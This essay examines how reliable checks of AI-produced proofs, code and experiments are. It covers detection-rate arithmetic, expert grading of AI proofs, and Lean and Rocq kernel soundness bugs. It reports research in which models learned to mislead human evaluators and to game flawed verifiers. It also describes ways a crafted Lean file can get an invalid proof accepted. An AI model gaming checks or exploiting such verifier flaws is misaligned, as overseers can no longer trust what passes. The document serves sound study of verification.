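# Checking AI-produced proofs, code and experiments

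## What a passed check tells you

AI systems now produce proofs, code and experiments faster than people can read them, so researchers rely on checks such as a second reader, a set of tests, a program that verifies proofs, or a repeat of the experiment. Any of these can pass incorrect work. How much gets passed depends on the quality of the check and on how much incorrect work is submitted to it, and it can increase when the AI system has learned to satisfy that particular check.

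### Proofs, programs and experiments

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a claim, each following from the ones before. Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols. They leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and they rely on other experts to notice mistakes. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, usually Lean for AI-produced mathematics.

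A unit test runs a piece of a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. A pass is evidence about that input and little else. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret". Twenty-five AI-written solutions did not convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text, and all 25 passed.

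In a machine-learning experiment, researchers change something about how they build or use a model and measure whether this affects its score on some task. A model can score well on questions it has already seen by remembering them. Researchers therefore keep a held-out test set, which they don't use for training or tuning, only to measure the final result.

You can check an experiment by reproducing it, which means running the original code on the original data again, or by replicating it, which means testing the same claim with new data or a new implementation. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms almost the same way, but counts only studies that collect their own data as replications. It also warns that scientific fields use the two words in contradictory ways. A reproduction should give almost identical numbers even if the code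 contains a mistake, because running the code again repeats the mistake. A replication can agree with the original study more or less closely.

### Two numbers that describe a check

The detection rate of a check is the share of wrong work that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. Both are necessary, since a check that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. (Papers on AI training often call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive". In medicine the same phrase means a false alarm.)

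The two rates can differ widely between checks of the same material. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and their mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. An AI model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers (a detection rate of about 66%) and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

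A reader usually wants to know how likely a piece of work is to be wrong given that it passed. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results and 300 of them contain a serious error. The check has a detection rate of 80%, so it stops 240 of the wrong results and passes 60. It also passes 95% of the 700 sound results, which is 665. In total 725 results pass, and 60 of those, about 8%, are wrong.

This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads as follows, with *e* for the share of outputs that contain a serious error, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

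P(wrong | passed) = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the formula gives these shares of wrong work among the work that passed:

| Outputs with a serious error | Detection 95% | Detection 80% | Detection 40% | Detection 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| 30% | 2% | 8% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 39% | 47% |

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the share of passed results that are wrong. In the worked example, raising the rate from 5% to 20% increases that share only from about 8% to about 10%. But the check then rejects 140 sound results instead of 35.

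An error rate of 30% is a round number, but a plausible one. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, machine-learning theorists who had written a 50-page paper with AI agents in the summer of 2025 estimated that perhaps three-quarters of AI proofs were correct. That estimate is an impression from use, and newer tools have since surpassed the ones they used. Applying the formula requires an error rate for the particular system and kind of task.

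Researchers can sometimes directly measure how much of the work that passed a check is wrong. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for a popular programming benchmark and ran them on 11,041 AI-written code changes that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. The true share of wrong changes could be higher, because the stronger tests also miss errors, or lower, because a test can require details that the task didn't specify. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with overly strict new tests tied to the behaviour of one reference solution, and revised or removed those tests.

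### When the AI system has learned to pass

The detection rate depends on both the check and the errors in the results being checked, though the calculation so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose developers train the AI system to satisfy this check, and detection falls from 80% to 40%. Now 180 wrong results pass alongside the same 665 sound ones, and the share of passed results that are wrong rises to about 21%. The pass rate also rises, from 72.5% to 84.5%, so anyone who watches only the pass rate will think the system has improved.

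Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a drop of this kind in how often human evaluators detected errors. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for output that people approve of, usually using an automatic substitute for their judgement. The team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers the model gave before RLHF and 65.1% of those it gave afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models became barely more correct.

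The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but wrong programs could still pass every test they wrote. Models the team trained on true correctness misled people far less. The models were small by 2026 standards and the time limits were tight, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to an expert with a week to check the work. But the mechanism does not depend on the time limit, because it requires only a gap between what the reward measures and what is true.

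Automatic checks have the same weakness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the truth exactly. A small model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. One flawed check tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. When trained against this check, the model learned to pad its list, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its score on the flawed check reached 0.940, while its score on the exact measure fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact measure raised the exact score to 0.871 on average. In ten repeat runs across different set-ups, training against the flawed check always produced a worse model than training against the exact measure, but the size of the gap varied too much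 to predict.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that developers cannot, in general, tell from the training records alone whether a check has passed wrong work. The paper calls such work "accepted errors". Two worlds could have the same check and the same training run, with everything the check accepts being right in one world and some of it being wrong in the other. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so the records are identical, and no monitor that reads only those records can tell the worlds apart. An estimate of the detection rate has to come from outside the records, either from work with known errors or from audits that establish the truth about a sample of accepted work.

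*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument under the name "optimisation pressure". Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument is persuasive about detection, but it leaves open whether accepted work gets worse overall, because a better system also makes fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi report one checker whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. If the stronger model errs only 10% of the time, the formula with a 17% detection rate gives about 9% errors among the answers that pass, close to the 8% in the original example. A pass would then be about as reliable as before, even though the model is much better.

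Human reviewers can also no longer rely on careful prose as a sign of careful work. Both once took effort, but AI output is "plausible by construction", as Cook puts it in *Automation and Validation*. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. This is a correlation, and the study inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts. Its data end in June 2024, so they reflect an earlier generation of tools.

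The same study found that authors posted 36% to 60% more papers after they took up AI, depending on the archive. A larger volume of papers does not itself change the 8% in the example, but it increases the number of wrong results that pass, from 8 in a hundred passed papers to 800 in ten thousand. The number of reviewers does not grow as fast, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers may come under pressure to hurry, which would also lower the detection rate. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that somebody must still check, explain and understand AI-produced proofs.

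### Results that carry a certificate

Some results avoid most of these difficulties because they come with a certificate, which lets anyone confirm them with far less effort than it took to find them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Who proposed the factors, and what they were trained to do, makes no difference. In the formula, *d* is 1, so the share of passed results that are wrong is zero, however unreliable the source.

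A famous problem in algebra fell this way in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a second polynomial map undoes the first. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable. It sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

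(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A tedious but routine calculation confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to two places. Nobody needed to know how Claude Fable had arrived at the map to check this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, and note that other independent checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

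Most research proofs offer no such shortcut. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that call for complete arguments in specialised fields. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that for these problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Rewriting an argument as a formal proof provides a certificate, because a computer can then confirm every step. But it certifies only the theorem as the author typed it, and Cook thinks it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing than that the proof checker has failed.

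A certificate may also exist for only one side of a question. One failing input proves that a program is faulty, but no number of passed tests proves it correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this asymmetry affects small models in training. They gave a model a fixed reward *b* for a verdict that was not checked, such as "this program is correct", and a reward *r* for the opposite verdict only if the model attached a valid certificate. If a model's certificates are valid with probability *p*, bluffing earns *b* and an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. No run in which *pr* exceeded *b* at the start ended in wholesale bluffing. Most runs in which *pr* started below *b* did, unless the model got better at producing certificates in time. They also used logic puzzles in which either verdict can have a certificate, and there, models rewarded only for valid certificates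 stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

Machine-learning experiments rarely produce a certificate that a claim is true or that it is false. A claim that a new training method raises accuracy by two points rests on the code, the data, the choice of comparison and the runs the researcher chose to report. No short calculation confirms all of these, and repeating the experiment can take as much time and computing as the original. For such results, and for proofs in ordinary language, the value of a pass depends on how well the check detects the errors that the AI system tends to make.

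## Proofs in ordinary language that read well and are false

Experts can usually recognise a weak attempt at a hard mathematical problem within a page or two. The author misuses a standard term, skips over the central difficulty with the word "clearly", or seems not to know about the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. A reader can put such a paper aside without finding the exact mistake.

A false proof by a current AI system shows few outward signs of error. The model mostly uses terms correctly, cites theorems that exist, and divides the argument into lemmas (intermediate results) of a sensible size. It writes the false step in the same tone as the true steps around it. The reader therefore has to check every line, which can take weeks for a long research paper.

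Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, avoids having to judge written proofs by including only problems whose solutions a program can check. Its makers explain that evaluating ordinary mathematical papers is "labor intensive and error-prone even for humans", and that they cannot rely on AI systems to do it for advanced material. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a thread on a forum for Lean users, Justin Asher wrote that AI also misses its own mistakes unless someone puts each part "under a microscope". He had some success in early 2025 by making a model check each sentence separately and then the whole proof, though this is one user's recollection of models that are now long out of date.

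### Where the argument fails

The examples here are simple enough that a reader can spot the error at once. In a research paper, the same error may be on page 40, in notation that only a few dozen people read fluently.

A wrong sign can make a proof's conclusion false even if every later line follows from the one before. Suppose an author wants to divide by x² − 4x + 3, and so has to show that it is never zero, but mistakenly rewrites it as (x − 2)² + 1. A square is never negative, so this new expression is always at least 1 and the division seems safe. The correct form is (x − 2)² − 1, which is zero at x = 1 and x = 3. A wrong constant often does less harm, because many theorems assert only that some finite bound exists, and a proof that arrives at 12 instead of 15 still establishes that.

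A model may also cite a real theorem that does not cover the case in the proof. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes both endpoints always reaches a largest value. Without the endpoints this can fail. On the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it. If a proof uses "the point where f is largest" on such an interval, that point may not exist. The reader recognises the theorem, knows it is true, and moves on. To catch the mistake, the reader has to look up the exact conditions of each cited theorem and check that the proof meets them.

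Experts may be especially likely to miss a wrong description of a standard construction, because they know the right version and can read it into the text. For example, mathematicians construct fractions from pairs of whole numbers (a, b), with b not zero, and treat (a, b) and (c, d) as the same fraction when ad = bc. If the text has a + d = b + c instead, 1/2 equals 2/3. The wrong condition looks familiar because mathematicians use it to construct the negative numbers.

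Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, missed an error of this kind in July 2026, although he has argued for nine years that computers should check proofs. He describes what happened in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post dated 20 July on his blog, the Xena Project. He needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, a topic in algebraic geometry, for his project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition together in ordinary language.

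Buzzard read the exposition and, the day before a workshop, passed it to Logos, a group whose formalisation tool he was trying out. On the first day of the workshop, the group told him that one of the claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample. He looked again, found that the AI-written text described a standard construction wrongly, and corrected it. Logos had proved the passage wrong rather than just flagging it as hard to follow, and Buzzard calls such a proof "a much more powerful statement". This is a single anecdote, and the exposition covered known theory, so a correct version already existed in print, which would not be the case for a new proof.

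A model can also give a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. If the written problem doesn't require the points to be distinct, you can put half of them at one spot and half at a second spot one unit away. Each point in the first half is then one unit from each point in the second, which gives n²/4 pairs, far more than Erdős expected. The proof is valid, but it doesn't answer his question. The real counterexample, which an OpenAI model found in May 2026, required tools from algebraic number theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

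Erdős's problems are prone to this kind of misreading because he sometimes stated them loosely. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Even a correct answer to the right question can be wrongly presented as new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-written solution to Erdős Problem 333. They believed it was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Checking the logic would not have revealed this, and Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

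### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far of how people cope with such proofs began on 6 October 2026. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the published results cover about 9% of them.

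Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model and estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this much computing costs very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. At least one result, a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

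By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are sometimes quick to confirm. To check most of the others, someone had to follow a long argument or rely on a formal proof.

OpenAI acknowledged that not all the results were settled. It consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the release, and it set up a procedure for revising the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the notes that accompanied the manuscripts. According to these notes, the papers were at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning applied to more than half of the release. Leech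 and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers had little besides the finished text for the others.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in algebraic geometry. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, 14 other proofs had needed repairs but survived.

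Together the withdrawals and repairs come to 17 of 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. This figure reflects only the errors that people found and reported in four days, which is not long enough to read one 199-page paper properly, so it is not the model's error rate. When OpenAI announced its solution to the unit distance problem in May, nine leading mathematicians contributed to a companion paper on that one proof. Nobody could arrange the same for 722 manuscripts at once. The figure also covers only the work OpenAI chose to publish, which may be much better than the model's average attempt.

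Leech and colleagues call repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and the history of human proofs supports this. In the autumn of 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans many papers and years. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, Quanta Magazine reports. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. His first version had problems, the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal check settled the matter only in November 2026. So 14 repairs are unremarkable, and might even be a low number. The three withdrawals are more serious because the argument itself failed in each case.

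They also show how one error can spread when a model produces many papers at once. Another manuscript in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

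Suppose, for illustration, that each manuscript has a 5% chance of introducing a fatal error, independently of the others. A paper that relies on two others is sound only if all three are free of such errors, which has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. Its risk of failure is therefore about 14%, even though its own chance of introducing an error is still 5%. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, but relying on that result is less risky because it has a Lean proof and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

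### What expert grading has found

To measure an error rate, someone has to grade a whole batch of proofs, including those nobody would otherwise read. Google DeepMind did this in January 2026 with Aletheia, its AI agent for mathematical research. The team set out to evaluate 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open, and experts graded the candidate solutions. According to figures cited by Joseph Myers, a participant in Asher's thread, the experts judged 137 solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, so about 69% of these 200 were wrong.

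A reader who looked only for logical errors would have accepted 63 of the 200 graded solutions, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question that Erdős had in mind. According to Quanta Magazine, the team reported new solutions to four problems and old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

In a passage quoted in the thread, the team explains that few people can grade such solutions, that even those experts need a long time, and that evaluating the model's output on every open problem would have been infeasible. Barreto wrote in the thread that he had pushed for translating the solutions into Lean, but that others rejected the idea because of the work needed to check that the formal statements were right. Myers thought formalisation could have helped separate the 137 from the 63, but not decide which of the 63 were interesting.

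We can't assume that Aletheia's 69% holds for other tasks. Open problems have already resisted at least some attempts, so few of them are easy. An agent could fail on most of them and still be reliable on the routine lemmas that mathematicians need every day.

Difficulty mattered just as much in an earlier and much smaller test. In *Gödel Test*, from September 2025, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five new problems in combinatorial optimisation, the study of how to choose the best option from a huge but finite set. They meant the problems to be simple for a specialist. For each one they supplied one or two papers from which the problem arose, but withheld their own conjecture about the answer. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems, though an expert still had to find and fix the faults. In one case it derived a valid result that refuted their conjecture.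 It failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth it proposed the same algorithm that they had in mind, but analysed it incorrectly. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and the test is mainly of historical interest.

An experimental OpenAI system attempted the problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' time limits, without the internet or other tools. Scientific American reported that three former medallists graded its proofs and found five of the six correct. First Proof, from February 2026, is a set of ten research-level problems drawn from the problem-setters' own unpublished work. Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* that OpenAI had solved half of them.

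| Date | System | Problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI system | 6 Olympiad problems | 5 correct |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 5 new problems, meant to be simple for specialists | 3 nearly correct, 2 failed |
| January 2026 | Aletheia | Open Erdős problems, 200 graded solutions | 137 flawed, 63 technically correct, 13 useful answers |
| February 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | 10 research problems | 5 reported solved |
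| October 2026 | Later internal OpenAI model | 372 open problems, 722 manuscripts | 3 withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days |

These rows do not form a trend, because the problems became harder while the systems became better. They also count different things. The system may have given up on an unsolved Olympiad problem, which does no harm to a reader, whereas Aletheia's 137 flawed solutions were wrong answers that an expert had to read and reject. No one has published how often the proofs that late-2026 models present as finished are wrong, for problems of a given difficulty.

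### Proofs that nobody reads

Many AI-written proofs go unread by experts. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system has generated, checked and written up the proof. He said that no human has read these papers or is going to read them.

Price says he cannot verify the solutions he obtains either. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something workable. He then relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who are willing to look at it. This has worked well. A May 2026 paper by the two, Terence Tao and others resolved Erdős Problem 1196. But the process depends on the goodwill of a few experts, who have less of it to spare as the number of papers grows.

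Some experts have stopped reading such proofs. On 11 July 2026, the day after the workshop at which Logos had corrected his text, Buzzard received a 12-page document from a colleague. It contained a counterexample, found by OpenAI's model Sol, that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the founders of modern algebraic geometry. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated mathematics in ordinary language and asked for the whole thing in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Claude Fable. He glanced through it to make sure it would not damage his computer, then convinced himself in less than five minutes that the counterexample was real.

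## How a computer checks a proof, and how the checker can fail

Buzzard could accept the Lean file so quickly because he looked only at what it was meant to prove and left Lean to check the steps. Whether that is safe depends on how Lean checks a file, which is easiest to see with a very small theorem.

### One theorem, from source file to verdict

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with this one:

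`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem is named "one_plus_one". Its formal statement is between the colon and ":=". The proof, which follows ":=", is the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself.

A part of Lean called the elaborator first translates the line into basic logical terms, filling in whatever a human reader would take for granted, such as which kind of number "1" is and which operation "+" stands for. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). In a longer proof the elaborator also runs tactics, small programs that carry out instructions like "simplify both sides" and write out the resulting steps in full.

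The translated proof then goes to the kernel. In Lean's logic every statement is a type, roughly a description that an object can fit, and a proof is an object that fits it. The kernel checks the fit. The object "rfl" fits any statement of the form a = a, so the kernel has to work out whether 1 + 1 and 2 come to the same thing. Two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The second rule turns 1 + S(0) into S(1 + 0), and the first turns that into S(1), which is 2. The two sides match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the theorem had 3 in place of 2, they would not match, and Lean would report an error.

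The elaborator is large, and anyone can extend it with new tactics and notation, so it probably contains mistakes. These mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel rejects any faulty proofs they produce. A kernel that accepts only valid proofs is called sound.

Finally, the command "#print axioms one_plus_one" lists the unproved assumptions the theorem depends on. This theorem has none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on up to three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection known not to be empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as mathematicians do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

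### Why a file that compiles may prove nothing

People write long proofs in pieces, and Lean offers the placeholder "sorry" for a piece that is still missing. This line compiles, with a warning:

`theorem wrong : 1 + 1 = 3 := sorry`

Lean has added an axiom called sorryAx, from which anything follows. If a second theorem relies on "wrong", the editor gives it the same two blue ticks as a complete proof, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. An author can also declare 1 + 1 = 3 to be an axiom, and then Lean gives no warning. Both show up in the list of axioms, the first as sorryAx and the second under the name the author gave it. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore accepts no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

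Checking the list of axioms does not catch every problem, because a Lean file can run its own programs while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to add notation and tactics. But such a program could also store a theorem without sending it to the kernel, change what a symbol in the statement means, or delete files on the reader's computer. The tool lean4checker sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which exposes theorems that skipped it the first time, but it doesn't help with the other two problems.

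The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This makes sense even if nobody intends harm, because a model trained to get files accepted may find a way to do so without a valid proof, just as the models in the access-policy experiment learned to pad their lists.

The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. Someone the reader trusts writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with "sorry" where the proof should go. The AI system supplies a solution file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exports the proof as plain data that cannot run anything. It then confirms, outside the sandbox, that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge file exactly,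 that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

Comparator can also pass the proof to other kernels. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda is therefore unlikely to contain the same programming mistakes as Lean's own kernel.

This isolation takes time. Axiom Math offers a faster checker that relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly. Its documentation, *verify_proof*, acknowledges that a sufficiently creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid, and recommends slower tools for untrusted code.

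### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the fault to Lean's developers as issue 14576.

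A kernel that accepts one proof of False will accept a "proof" of any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by the difference between any two numbers shows that the difference is 0, so all numbers are equal. Kumar's file had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure in particular.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, traces the fault to definitions that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel constructs a simpler helper version. If the definition had an extra parameter that the rest of it never used, the helper version omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An expression that made no logical sense could therefore go unnoticed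 there. Ordinary Lean code could not do this because the elaborator checks that spot, so the proof had to use metaprogramming to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda checked that spot too, but the older version had an unrelated fault. When an expression extracted one component from a composite object, the older version did not verify the name of the object's type. The nonsensical expression in Kumar's file was exactly the kind it let through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

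According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug worked even through comparator because the bad proof survived the export. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The case also shows that multiplying the kernels' error rates can understate the risk. If each kernel wrongly passes one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only one in a million. But that calculation applies only to proofs that are faulty by accident. Kumar's file was tailored to both bugs, and a search that continues until every checker accepts will find such a file if one exists. A third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped much, because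 it had inherited this part of the design, including the bug, from the official kernel.

### More bugs, most of them found with AI

Six days before Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, Lean's developers had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It too could make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) points out, and the bug did not affect comparator.

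After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to examine the kernel and found further mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs (including the two from July) and a possible sixth. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator with only Lean's own kernel.

Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, has had similar trouble. People working with Claude found seven bugs in its kernel in early 2026, and another became known in August. Type theories such as Rocq's sort types into levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself and produce a paradox. A user can switch off the check on these levels inside one section of a file. The August bug left the check off in the kernel after the section ended, although Rocq reported it as on again. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*,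 an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the resulting proof of False used no axioms, so Rocq's equivalent of the axiom list showed nothing unusual. A bug report by Vasilev (2026) shows corrected packages in October.

The list did reveal a fault outside the kernel that Trail of Bits, a security company, described in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a proof a few lines long, with blue ticks. To save time, a Lean proof can run a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the answer without checking it. For one function that extracts pieces of text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers on extreme inputs, and together those answers produce a contradiction. But trusting compiled code counts as an additional axiom, so "#print axioms" listed a fourth item, which a reader who knew the standard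 three would have noticed.

People had overlooked some of these faults for a long time, and AI systems found many of them within a few months. This helps Lean as long as the finders report the faults. But someone who wants a false proof accepted could use AI to find them too, and so could a model in training whose reward depends on whether the kernel accepts its proofs.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and related systems assume a few simple principles and use them to derive the machinery for complicated definitions outside the kernel. Mistakes there cannot produce a contradiction, but the derivations are tedious. Lean and Rocq build much of this machinery into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that part.

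Paulson also doubts the value of independent kernels. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when you need it. De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens this objection, because nanoda caught all of the additional mistakes that Selsam's search uncovered. But those mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that someone had put forward, so Paulson's point about errors in practice still stood. His argument about the size of the kernel seems stronger than this one.

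### Whether the logic itself is sound

All these faults were in programs. A contradiction in the rules the programs are meant to follow would be far worse, because debugging could not remove it and every correct kernel would share it.

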